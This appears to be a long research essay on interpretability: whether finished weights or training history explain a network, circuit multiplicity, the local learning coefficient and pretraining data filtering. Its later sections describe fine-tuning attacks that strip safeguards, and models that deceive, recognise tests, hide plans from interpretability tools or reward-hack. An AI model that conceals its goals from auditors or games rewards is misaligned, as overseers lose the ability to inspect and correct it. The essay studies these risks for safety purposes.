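An investigator with a network's weights can copy the network exactly, measure everything in it, and undo any damage, whereas a physiologist works with partial measurements of an animal that may not survive the experiment. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested how much this kind of access would help neuroscientists. They applied common neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I. The chip has 3,510 transistors, and engineers understand it at every level.

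The researchers treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing certain others stopped only one game, and a neuroscientist might wrongly have called one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor". The transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, so a transistor can matter to one game and not another without being specialised for either.

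Observing the transistors was also misleading, because the activity of some closely followed the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although they had no direct part in setting it. Jonas and Kording concluded that these methods would not be enough to understand a brain, even with unlimited data.

Their result is a serious warning about ablation, but it gives little support for studying a system's history. Engineering students learn how the chip works from ideas such as registers and adders, without studying how its designers arrived at them. The neuroscience methods lacked the right concepts and sufficiently specific experiments. Jonas and Kording thought removing transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Wang and colleagues did something similar with GPT-2 small by using sentences that isolate one task. They also used path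 patching to test connections that removing a component would not have identified.

The chip may be easier to explain than a network, because people designed it in modules. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, were much less hopeful about explaining networks. They noted that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights that nobody can summarise. They thought this was because the weights have to store information about a complicated world. Following three rules is enough to never lose at tic-tac-toe, despite its 255,168 possible games, but nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well. Similarly, knowing about balloons means knowing many separate facts, such as that they are made of rubber or foil and that clowns carry them.

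Lillicrap and Kording therefore urged neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works. People who favour studying training can reasonably cite this, but it is not an argument for using checkpoints, because Lillicrap and Kording found the recipe (the objective, the architecture and the learning rule) understandable. The 25 copies of BERT that Chen and colleagues compared shared a recipe, so the recipe alone cannot explain why one copy handles grammar differently from another.

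The balloon argument gives a good reason to doubt that anyone will write a short summary of everything a large network has learned. But someone could explain how the network retrieves a fact without such a summary, just as they could explain a library's catalogue without having read the books. Lillicrap and Kording acknowledged that researchers might one day understand a trained image classifier, and hoped for an "intermediate language" in which people could write a powerful network directly, without training it. Two years later, the hand-built curve detectors achieved this for one small part of InceptionV1.

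Complete records of training would not guarantee understanding. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) notes that researchers already know an artificial network's connections, activity, learning rule and "entire developmental experience". But they still have to decide what would count as understanding it. Simon and colleagues likewise see complexity as the main obstacle to a theory of deep learning, since nothing about the learning process is hidden.

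### Does training resemble development or evolution?

Biologists can rarely repeat the history they study. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts brains with language models, whose training histories researchers can measure, replicate and manipulate. The closest biological equivalent may be Richard Lenski's experiment with *E. coli* bacteria. His laboratory started twelve populations in 1988 and froze samples every 500 generations, much as researchers save checkpoints while training a network. After about 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, which these bacteria normally cannot do. The laboratory then thawed earlier samples and let them evolve again, which is like restarting training from a checkpoint. None of the samples from the first 15,000 generations gained the ability, but some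 later ones did, which suggests that earlier mutations had made it more likely.

It is harder to say whether training itself is like evolution. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, a set of rough notes that he warned he might not stand by, Olah (2021) compares training to the evolution of an alien organism and interpretability to the study of its anatomy. But he also calls the study of a network over training "developmental anatomy", which likens training to development instead. The weights correspond to DNA in one of his comparisons and to a body in another. These comparisons are useful separately but do not combine into a single analogy.

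The mathematics favours development. In a simple model of natural selection, the share $p_i$ of a population that carries variant $i$ changes from one generation to the next according to

$$p_i' = p_i\,\frac{f_i}{\bar f}$$

where $f_i$ is the variant's average number of offspring and $\bar f$ is the average for the population. If 10 per cent carry a variant that leaves 20 per cent more offspring than average, 12 per cent will carry it in the next generation. Gradient descent changes a weight $w$ in one network:

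$$w' = w - \eta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the slope of the loss is 3 and the learning rate is 0.01, the weight falls by 0.03. Natural selection can favour a variant only after it exists. Gradient descent calculates which way to move every weight without building and comparing the alternatives. A definition of function that requires a population of competing variants therefore does not fit a head in a single training run. Wright's definition still can, because a head may exist as a result of how it affected the loss.

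An embryo grows according to genetic instructions that evolution has already shaped, whereas a network's random starting weights contain no instructions for an induction head. Training therefore explains much of why a network's parts suit their jobs, a role that evolution plays in animals. Olah also suggested that circuits could compete like species. If two circuits provide similar information, the better one leaves the other with little gradient, and training can eventually reuse the losing circuit's neurons. He offered this as speculation, but researchers could look for it in checkpoints.

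Training combines development and natural selection, because it forms one individual and also supplies the pressure that makes the individual's parts useful. Evolution across generations more closely resembles the work of developers, who keep the architectures that train well and use them in the next model. Fine-tuning adds a kind of inheritance that animals lack, because the new model starts with everything its predecessor learned.

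Evolution also provides an argument for studying finished models. Bats and dolphins evolved echolocation separately, because both had to navigate and find prey where they could see little. Olah compares this convergent evolution to the similar features that form in different networks, as do Simon and colleagues. If nearly every training run produces the same structure, the task, data or architecture probably explains it better than the accidents of any one run. Researchers can find such convergence by comparing finished networks, without any checkpoints, but the comparison does not show whether the networks developed the structure in the same way.

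Simon and colleagues hope that a theory of training will do for interpretability what evolution did for biology. They call the theory "learning mechanics" and expect it to resemble physics, with interpretability resembling biology. Like much of physics, it would mainly predict averages and other broad quantities. It might explain why transformers form name movers at all, but finding out why head 4.6 stopped being a name mover in a particular Pythia model would still require examining that model's checkpoints.

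## Which questions finished weights can and cannot settle

A physiologist can explain how a heart pumps without knowing how hearts evolved. An exact version of this claim holds for neural networks. Let $\theta$ be a model's final weights, $x$ an input, $y$ an output and $H$ the training history. Then

$$p(y \mid x, \theta, H) = p(y \mid x, \theta)$$

For anyone who has the weights and the input, learning the training history does not change the probability of any output. (The equation uses probabilities because language models usually choose each token partly at random.) In statistical terms, the weights screen off the history. The equation holds because the software that runs a model calculates the output from the input and the weights alone. Any effect of training on the model's behaviour today must therefore come through the weights, where an investigator can look for it. This is the strongest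 argument for studying finished models.

### Two runs that end at the same weight

Large networks practically never reach identical weights by different routes, but a network with a single weight $w$ easily can. Suppose that the network multiplies its input by $w$, and that each training example supplies a target $t$ for the weight. After each example, the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) changes $w$ by

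$$\tfrac{1}{2}(t - w) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{previous change})$$

The second term is called momentum, and most modern optimisers use some form of it. Runs A and B both start at zero and train on the same two examples in opposite orders.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| First example | Target 4: $w$ goes from 0 to 2 | Target 2: $w$ goes from 0 to 1 |
| Second example | Target 2: $w$ goes from 2 to 3 | Target 4: $w$ goes from 1 to 3 |
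| Final weight | 3 | 3 |
| After a third example with target 5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| The same, with a fresh optimiser | 4 | 4 |

Both finished networks multiply their input by 3, so an input of 2 gives 6 in either one. Nobody could tell from the number 3 which training run had produced it.

The two runs diverge on the third example because the optimiser still stores the size of the last change, which was 1 in run A and 2 in run B. The outcome of further training therefore depends on the weights, the optimiser's state $s$, the new data $D$, and chance, such as the random order of the examples. The earlier history drops out again:

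$$p(\theta' \mid \theta, s, D, H) = p(\theta' \mid \theta, s, D)$$

where $\theta'$ stands for the weights after the further training. Developers rarely release $s$, but people who fine-tune a downloaded model normally start with a fresh optimiser, and then the two runs give the same result. So an investigator who wants to know whether a little fine-tuning would remove a model's refusals does not need its training history. She can fine-tune a copy and find out.

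### Answers that exist but are hard to find

The equations assume complete knowledge of the weights, including everything that follows from them. A real investigator has only the weights and the results $T$ of the tests she has run so far. For her, $p(\text{claim} \mid T, H)$ can be very different from $p(\text{claim} \mid T)$. Suppose she has tried 10,000 prompts and found nothing wrong, and then learns that some training examples paired English prompts with Russian answers. The weights haven't changed, but she should now look for misplaced Russian, as the language-switching case in Claude Opus 4.6 illustrates.

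Weights can determine a behaviour that no feasible inspection would find. Similarly, a 600-digit number determines its prime factors, but nobody has a practical way to find them if it is the product of two large primes. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* cites research on how hard some questions about networks are to compute, and suggests that this difficulty may place fundamental limits on interpretability. Training history may not help either, since it may contain no sign of the behaviour.

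### Four kinds of question

The two small runs suggest a way to test whether a question is about the weights, which is to ask whether its answer could differ between two runs that end at the same weights. The network gives the same output for an input of 2 after either run, but the last training example was different in each, so no future method could recover that example from the final weight.

The test is harder to apply to large networks, because two different histories will almost always produce different weights. The weights may then be evidence that one history is much more likely than another, so questions about which history is more likely are a fourth kind.

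| What the question is about | Example | What an investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Present computation | Does the model choose a rhyme before it starts the line? | Final weights (A) |
| A comparison with something outside the model | Did the model compose this passage or copy it from its training text? | A reference model (B) or the training data (C) |
| How a structure formed | Did in-context learning depend on induction heads when it first appeared? | Checkpoints (D) or new training runs (E) |
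| A past that left traces | Which of two groups of facts did the model learn more recently? | Final weights, usually with a reference model (A or B), and some tolerance for error |

Biderman and colleagues distinguish between asking why a model did something on a given input and asking why it developed the behaviour. They accept that the first question is useful to companies, for purposes such as product assurance and compliance, but consider it fundamentally limited as science, because an account of training can apply to every model that the training produces. That is a good reason to want general theories but a weaker reason to value the first question less, since a company about to release a model needs to know about that particular model.

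Finding out whether a model copied a passage can require its training data. The weights determine how likely the model is to write the passage, but it can be likely because it appeared in training or because it is easy to predict. Biderman and colleagues report that when a model seems to have memorised a text that appeared once in training, it has often reconstructed the text because it follows a common template. An investigator can search the training data for the passage, but without that data she may have no way to distinguish the two explanations.

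Finding out when a structure formed requires checkpoints, and finding out why it formed usually requires altering the training, as in the smeared-key experiment. Whether another random seed would have produced the same structure is a question about the training recipe, and one finished model is only a single sample of what that recipe produces. Comparing several finished models trained from the same recipe with different seeds can answer it without checkpoints.

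The same question about a model can have more than one meaning. "Which training examples caused this behaviour?" could mean how much each example contributed in this model, given the order in which it saw them, or how much each would contribute in a typical model if developers shuffled the data and trained again. According to Biderman and colleagues, the answers differ because data from late in training has more influence, and researchers often confuse the two. Similarly, "What is this attention head for?" can mean what the head contributes now or why it exists.

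### Traces of the order of training

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, looked in a finished model for signs of the order in which it had learned things. They took 16,000 historical figures and replaced their names with meaningless strings so the model could not recognise them. They split the figures into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, on questions and answers about one group after another. Then they asked the model a new question about each person, such as what the string meant, and averaged its activations for each group. The six averages lay in the order of training along one direction in the activations.

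Linear probes could tell members of the first group from members of the last with over 90 per cent accuracy, even for people the researchers had left out when training the probes. When the researchers mixed all six groups from the start, the probes did no better than guessing. Differences in the size of the activations or in the model's confidence explained little of the effect. After 30 more passes through the data with all the groups mixed, the probes' accuracy had fallen only to about 63 per cent.

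It is less clear what the direction records. Retraining the model on an earlier group moved that group to the "most recent" end, so the direction does not record when the model was first trained on something. But training on one group for 15 passes instead of five also moved it towards that end, so an investigator could mistake heavy training for recent training. Retraining on one group also sometimes reversed the order of the groups that came after it. Recency alone cannot explain why the signal survived the mixed training, when the model was trained on every group equally recently.

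Krasheninnikov and colleagues needed to know the training order to label the data for their probes. Someone with only the final weights of an unfamiliar model would not have those labels. There may be a way around this, because the direction was roughly the same in four fine-tuning runs with different invented names. A direction calculated from two of the runs also put the groups from the other two in order. An investigator with the same starting model could perhaps fine-tune her own copy in a known order, find the direction, and use it to date what someone else's version had learned. The researchers suggest trying a direction found this way on pretraining data, but they have not done so. All their experiments involved fine-tuning models with at most 8 billion parameters.

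Single training examples left much weaker traces than whole groups of people. In another experiment, every person appeared in both training stages, but with different questions in each. Probes could identify which stage had contained a particular question only about 60 per cent of the time, and this signal vanished after mixed training. It is also hard to detect whether a model was trained on a particular text. Biderman and colleagues cite a study in which methods for doing this barely beat guessing on the Pythia models, partly because most of the training text had been used only about once.

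### Traces of ancestry and data

A model's ancestry can be easier to recover. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model stays much closer to its base model than to one that started from different random weights. An investigator who suspects that a company built its model on someone else's can compare the two sets of weights (level B). Closeness alone does not show which model came first, because the distance is the same in both directions. A simple comparison can also miss a relationship, since someone can reorder the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, without changing the model's outputs.

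Researchers have also tried to work backwards from the weights to the training data. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, started with a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, $\theta_0$ and $\theta_f$. They searched a large collection of public text for a set of passages $B$ that would have pushed the weights in the same direction, by making this sum as large as possible:

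$$\sum_{x \in B} g(x) \cdot (\theta_f - \theta_0)$$

where $g(x)$ is the push that passage $x$ would give to the weights. To make up for the missing checkpoints, they also calculated pushes at points on the straight line between the two sets of weights.

In one test, the fine-tuned model sorted news stories into four categories. Morris and colleagues chose 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, labelled them with the fine-tuned model, and trained a model on the labelled passages. This model reached 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 66 per cent for passages chosen at random and 88 per cent for the real training data. The method did less well on film reviews, reaching 64 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for random passages and 81 per cent for the real data.

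These passages are substitutes for the training data. They shared only slightly more vocabulary with the real news stories than random passages did (85 per cent against 82). The change in the weights evidently reveals more about what the model learned from the data than about which texts the data contained. An auditor could use such substitutes to imitate the fine-tuning, but they would be poor evidence that a company had used a particular copyrighted article.

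Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, set themselves an easier task, which was to estimate the proportions of different kinds of text in the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 on known mixtures, for example of sport, business and other news, then tried to recover each mixture from the weights before and after. They too lacked checkpoints by design, and made 15 imitations by blending the two sets of weights:

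$$\tilde{\theta}_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,\theta_0 + \alpha_t\,\theta_f$$

with $\alpha_t$ rising from near 0 to near 1. At each blend they measured how strongly sample texts of each kind would push the model towards its final weights. The table gives the average error in each estimated proportion.

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guess equal proportions | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Blended checkpoints | 0.046 | 0.104 |
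| Real checkpoints | 0.074 | 0.121 |

The blends did better than the real checkpoints, although they contain no information beyond the two endpoints. This counts against the assumption that checkpoints always help, but it shows only that this method made worse use of the real checkpoints, not that they contained less information. Blends would also be a poor guide to when a feature formed, because their proportions do not depend on time and the model probably never passed through them.

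The method needs more than level B because the investigator must have samples from the source of the fine-tuning data. The best version also learns from many extra fine-tuning runs that she carries out herself with known mixtures. The tests covered small models and datasets of 5,000 examples, a much smaller problem than recovering the pretraining mixture of a commercial model.

### Several circuits in one model

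Even a question about present computation can have several answers that pass the same tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* shows that a network can contain many circuits for the same task, although researchers often write about "the" circuit. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit, and 85 worked perfectly. On average, each could be read as a system of logic gates in about 536 ways. When the researchers widened the layers from two neurons to five, the median number of such explanations rose from 38 to 910,000.

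Training history may not be able to choose between these explanations, for two reasons. Each checkpoint is itself a finished set of weights, so the same search would probably find many circuits there too. And since all 85 circuits belong to the same final weights, any fact about which ones the network relies on now is already in those weights. Checkpoints could show which connections formed first and whether the ability arrived with them, but that would explain how the network came to solve the task, not how it solves it now. The researchers also varied the training itself. Adding noise to the inputs left fewer working circuits but more interpretations overall, and they doubted that any such change would remove the problem entirely.

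Larger models have the same problem. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) reports 12 searches of GPT-2 small that differed only in their random seed. The circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well, but the overlap between any two was generally 0.5 to 0.7, where 1 would mean identical connections. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), Chen, Jin and colleagues penalised overlap to find different circuits. They found two for the indirect-object task in GPT-2, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both chose the right name every time, but they shared only 96 connections.

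Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms coexist in the model's normal operation, but their results leave room for doubt. To test each circuit, they switched off more than 96 per cent of the model's connections, a state in which it never normally runs. A flexible search may have assembled a mechanism that works in this state but that the intact model does not use. Removing either of the two circuits from the model also reduced accuracy to about 46 per cent, even though nearly all of the other remained, so they do not behave like independent spare copies.

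The number of circuits a researcher finds also depends on how easily the model changes its answer. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Overwriting 12 neurons with their activations from a simpler question (who is the main character?) often changed the answer, for example from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz then tested every subset of the 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had only weakly preferred its original answer, and in 4 of the 13 where the preference was stronger. The study is small, and Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and stronger preferences after seeing some of the results. Still, it suggests that some apparently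 alternative circuits are just different ways to change an answer that was already close to changing.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, give the best reason to doubt that there are many distinct explanations that training history could help us choose between. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits looked specialised, and those for rare words were larger. But connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and in all but the smallest model a shared core achieved at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches with words of the same frequency gave different circuits. Makou and colleagues concluded that the differences came mostly from the search method. To check that their tests could detect a real difference,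 they applied them to small transformers trained to follow two separate rules, and the tests detected the difference.

If they are right, it makes little sense to ask which of the 75 circuits training "really" produced, because most of the variation arose after training ended. The shared core is a better subject for historical study. Researchers could repeat the extraction on Pythia's checkpoints to see whether the core forms when the models learn to copy.

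## What research on training claims to add

People who study training can accept that the final weights determine what a model does. They mainly argue that explaining why a behaviour developed matters more. Biderman and colleagues, who take this view, compare current practice to film crews leaving mistakes to be fixed in post-production. For example, when OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied but left the underlying bias in place.

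### Predict, intervene, design

Biderman and colleagues propose judging progress by three abilities. Prediction means forecasting a property of a model before its training has finished, and ideally before it has started. Intervention means noticing that a training run is heading toward an undesirable result and redirecting it. Design means choosing the properties first and then building a procedure that reliably produces them. None of these abilities proves understanding, since someone could predict by fitting a curve to past runs, or find a good procedure by trying many.

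Prediction works best for the loss, which developers can forecast fairly accurately from a model's size and computing budget. Researchers have also made some progress in predicting memorisation. Biderman and others guessed before running experiments that a model would be more likely to memorise text it read late in training. Their first results showed no effect of order, but later researchers with better methods confirmed the guess. Nobody can yet reliably say which passages a large model will memorise. Partly trained copies of the model, called checkpoints, predict this better than smaller finished models do, which is direct evidence that checkpoints contain useful information.

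Designing training to produce a chosen behavior is further off. Suppose a developer wants an image generator's pictures of each profession to show the same share of women as that profession has in the United States. Training on data with those proportions doesn't achieve this, and Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that does.

Researchers who study training take one of Darwin's predictions as their model of a good prediction. In 1862 he examined an orchid with a nectar tube nearly 30 centimetres long, and concluded that Madagascar must have a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the bottom. Naturalists found the moth about four decades later. But Darwin made this prediction from a full-grown flower. He needed a theory of how flowers and insects depend on each other, but he didn't need a record of how this orchid had evolved.

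### Removing knowledge before a model learns it

The best evidence that changing a model's training can make it safer comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). Anyone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it, and a few hundred steps usually undo the safeguards that developers add after training. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model would be harder to corrupt if it had never learned the dangerous material.

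The researchers trained three 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on unfiltered text. For the other two, they removed documents related to biological weapons, using harmless but related biology as a stand-in for the dangerous knowledge. A simple program flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list. The strong filter removed everything flagged, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training phase. The weaker filter differed only in a short final phase, when it used a small language model to find and keep flagged documents that were harmless.

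The standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge is easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model scored each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no loss of general ability.

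The table compares filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard added after training that scrambles a model's activations on harmful topics.

| Test | Filtered data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | Little knowledge | Little knowledge |
| After fine-tuning on Wikipedia text | Unchanged | Safeguard soon fails |
| After fine-tuning on the removed kind of biology | Resists for up to 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner |
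| Answer supplied in the prompt | Uses it | Mostly fails to use it |
| Fine-tuning and answer supplied | Fails | Fails |

Ten thousand steps is a large improvement on earlier safeguards, but it would not do much to stop a determined attacker. The researchers' own attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. They think good data would be harder to obtain than computing power, because the dataset they used and its test questions cost over $200,000 to make.

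O'Brien and colleagues expected that adding false biology to the training data would protect the models further. Instead, fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because it made them better at guessing on biology quizzes.

Filtering may not work for every kind of harm. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small number of documents, but a model can be toxic, or try to help with a harmful request, without knowing any such facts. If they are right, filtering would be a poor defence against a tendency to deceive.

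This is strong evidence that developers can stop a model from acquiring certain knowledge, but weaker evidence that studying how models change during training is useful. The researchers chose the filters before training began and tested the models after it ended, so they did not need a theory of training or any knowledge of what happened in between. The experiment is therefore closer to design than to intervention in Biderman and colleagues' sense.

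### The local learning coefficient

A more mathematical programme uses singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings give the same results. The research organisation Timaeus and its collaborators apply it to neural networks. They called this work developmental interpretability, though many people now use the name for any study of models during training.

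Their basic tool measures how quickly the set of good weights shrinks as an investigator becomes stricter about what counts as good. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, start from weights $w^*$ where the loss is at a minimum. They consider the volume $V(\epsilon)$ of nearby weights whose loss is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of that minimum. In the simplest cases, as $\epsilon$ becomes small,

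$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. (Some minima need an extra logarithmic factor.)

If a network has a single weight $w$ and a loss of $w^2$, the loss is below $\epsilon$ when $w$ lies between $-\epsilon^{1/2}$ and $\epsilon^{1/2}$. This interval has length $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so the coefficient is 1/2. If the loss is $w^4$ instead, the interval has length $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ and the coefficient is 1/4.

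| Tolerance | Interval for $w^2$ | Interval for $w^4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |

The $w^4$ minimum is flatter, so more weights remain acceptable as the tolerance shrinks. It also takes less information to specify, because each halving of the tolerance adds only a quarter of a bit, compared with half a bit for $w^2$.

In a network with $d$ weights whose loss rises quadratically in every direction, the coefficient is $d/2$. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to the coefficient, so it is roughly half the number of weights that affect the loss, with those that have only a slight effect counting for less. Networks have many directions in which the weights can change without affecting the loss, a property called degeneracy, so their coefficients are much lower than $d/2$.

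Nobody can measure these volumes directly in a large network. Lau and colleagues instead wander through the weights near $w^*$, using training updates with added noise and a pull back towards the start, and record how much the loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\right)$$

Here $L_n$ is the loss on $n$ examples and $\beta$ is $1/\ln n$. With 10,000 examples, an average rise in loss of 0.01 gives a coefficient of about 11.

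Estimating the coefficient takes one set of weights and some data resembling the training data, so researchers can do it for a finished model without its training history (level A, or level C if they want the loss on the real training data). Lau and colleagues trained image classifiers with different settings, most of which reached almost no error on their training examples. Higher learning rates and smaller batches gave lower coefficients and better accuracy on new images, so the coefficient could distinguish networks with nearly the same training loss.

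### Why the theory predicts stages

Singular learning theory describes an ideal learner that assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights and updates these probabilities as it sees more data. The learner favours the region of weights with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

$$F = nL + \lambda \ln n$$

where $L$ is the lowest loss in the region. The first term penalises inaccuracy and the second penalises complexity.

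Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.50 and a coefficient of 10, and another has a loss of 0.48 and a coefficient of 40. With 1,000 examples, their free energies are about 569 and 756, so learning favors the simpler solution. With 100,000 examples, they are about 50,115 and 48,460, so learning favors the more accurate one. The switch comes at around 14,000 examples. If real networks behave similarly, they should learn in stages, with the coefficient rising as more complex solutions replace simpler ones.

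Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for such stages in a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and no MLPs. They estimated the coefficient at many checkpoints (level D) and placed a boundary wherever the curve levelled off, which gave five stages. The model learned which tokens tend to follow which in the first stage and longer common phrases in the second. Previous-token heads began to form in the third and induction heads in the fourth, when in-context learning also improved. Other random seeds gave similar stages.

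The stages agree with earlier findings about induction heads, and the method placed the boundaries without using any information about these structures. However, Hoogland and colleagues found the boundaries first and then looked for changes that matched them. A model learns so much in early training that some match is likely, so this is weaker evidence than predicting the next stage would have been.

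### A circuit found by following the heads

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) is the programme's best evidence that it has discovered something new. The paper calculates the coefficient for one attention head at a time by letting only that head's weights vary. In a small model of the same kind, heads that did similar jobs had coefficients that followed similar curves over training. Heads with low coefficients tended to follow simple rules, such as induction or matching brackets. Those with high coefficients had memorised many multigrams, which are sets of tokens that often occur in the same order, though not always next to each other.

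At first, heads in both layers memorised simple multigrams independently. Around the end of the third stage, the first-layer heads began to forget some of these and to support the second-layer heads, which took on more complex patterns such as nested brackets. The researchers call this the multigram circuit. Their evidence for the cooperation includes composition scores, which measure how much a later head reads from the part of the residual stream that an earlier head writes to. The scores for all the first-layer multigram heads changed direction together.

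Barez and colleagues note that nobody had documented this circuit before, and that researchers can use the method without specifying in advance what kind of head they are looking for. Someone with only the final weights could have calculated the last set of composition scores and perhaps found the circuit that way, but would not have seen that the first-layer heads had once done a different job. The method takes a lot of compute, and researchers have demonstrated it only on toy models.

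Sources disagree about whether this method scales to large models. Timaeus reports estimating the basic coefficient in models with billions of parameters, often with consistent results from only a few hundred samples. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes such estimators as needing many passes through the data before they settle. Both could be right, because a sampler can repeatedly give the same wrong answer before it settles.

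### From reading structure to choosing data

In 2025, Timaeus and its collaborators extended the coefficient to susceptibilities, which measure how part of a model would respond to a slight change in the training data. Suppose the new data contain a small extra share $h$ of computer code. The susceptibility of some measurement $\phi$, such as one that tracks a single attention head, is

$$\chi = \left.\frac{d}{dh}\,\mathbb{E}_h[\phi]\right|_{h=0}$$

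where the average is over weights near the current ones. This again needs only one checkpoint. If two heads respond similarly to many kinds of data, they may belong to the same circuit.

In early 2026, George Wang and Daniel Murfet reversed the calculation. In their method, patterning, a researcher decides how a structure should change and then solves for the change in data that should produce it. They made the induction circuit in a small language model form earlier or later by weighting some training examples more than others. They also trained networks to check whether brackets were balanced, a task that several algorithms can solve, and influenced which algorithm the networks learned.

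Patterning is closer than data filtering to what Biderman and colleagues mean by design, because the researchers used a theory to choose the data. It is also a harder test than matching stages to known events, because the prediction came before the result. But they tested it only on tiny models, and others had already described the induction circuit in detail.

Hoogland (2025) argues in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* that data matter so much to the programme because every practical method of alignment is an ordinary training method with different data. For instance, training a model to imitate internet text gives it general abilities, and training it to imitate helpful answers makes it an assistant. If he is right, understanding alignment would largely mean understanding how data shape a model's internal structure.

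The theory has gaps that limit how far it supports this argument. It describes an ideal learner that compares all possible weights, while gradient descent moves one network along one path. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the connection between the two is not well understood. The coefficient is strictly defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a network is usually not at one during training. The theory also applies to a very broad class of models, so it doesn't yet explain why transformers in particular work so well.

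The programme's emphasis on sudden transitions may also be too narrow. Networks learn many things gradually, and a theory of why they generalise would be valuable whether or not they learn in jumps. The best argument for concentrating on jumps is that developers can anticipate a gradual change by extrapolating, while a sudden one may give them no time to react.

### Catching deception as it forms

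In 2022 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued for watching training on safety grounds. A model that is already deceptive may work against the people inspecting it, for example by recognising that they are testing it or by representing its plans in ways that their tools misread. A model has less ability or reason to hide deception while the tendency is still forming. Hubinger concluded that investigators should try to catch deception before it fully develops, even if their tools would be good enough to interpret an honest model.

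The argument is plausible but has little direct evidence. In *AuditBench*, auditors had the least success with certain models that were trained more strongly against confessing, which shows that concealment can make an audit harder. But those models had learned to conceal their flaws in conversation, not to defeat interpretability tools. Anthropic's auditors found signs of deceptive reasoning in early versions of Claude, but they did not show that the same reasoning would have been harder to find later.

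Barez and colleagues describe a related result in which internal features sometimes revealed emergent misalignment before behavioural tests did. This supports examining models' internal features during fine-tuning, but it does not show that those features later became harder to interpret.

There may also be no convenient period of training in which to look for emerging deception. Pretraining already exposes a language model to a great deal of text about lying, and fine-tuning might turn this knowledge into a habit of lying within a few steps. Investigators would also have to know what an early tendency to deceive looks like, which they might have to learn from finished deceptive models.

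Researchers could test Hubinger's argument with a model organism. They would save checkpoints while training it to pursue and conceal a goal, then run the same audit on each (level D). If he is right, auditors should do best after the goal appears but before the concealment is complete.

### Warnings found in hindsight

Research on training would be most useful if it could predict a dangerous ability before it appears. Barez and colleagues report that nearly all the evidence for such early warnings is retrospective. Researchers usually choose what to track only after studying the complete mechanism, as with the progress measures for modular addition. The evidence from the local learning coefficient is also mostly retrospective.

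A study that starts from known jumps in ability does not count false alarms. A signal might rise before nine out of ten jumps but also rise 40 times when no jump follows. It would look excellent in hindsight because it missed only one jump, but during training only 9 of its 49 alarms, or about 18 per cent, would be right.

Some researchers have forecast how models will behave. Barez and colleagues describe a method that relies on the finding that fine-tuning makes an ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. Researchers measured how this effect changes with the amount of fine-tuning data, then used small models to predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation. Another team used measurements taken during fine-tuning to predict reward hacking. Given one case that later led to reward hacking and one that did not, their method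 ranked the first higher 82 per cent of the time. Neither method required a full explanation of the mechanism.

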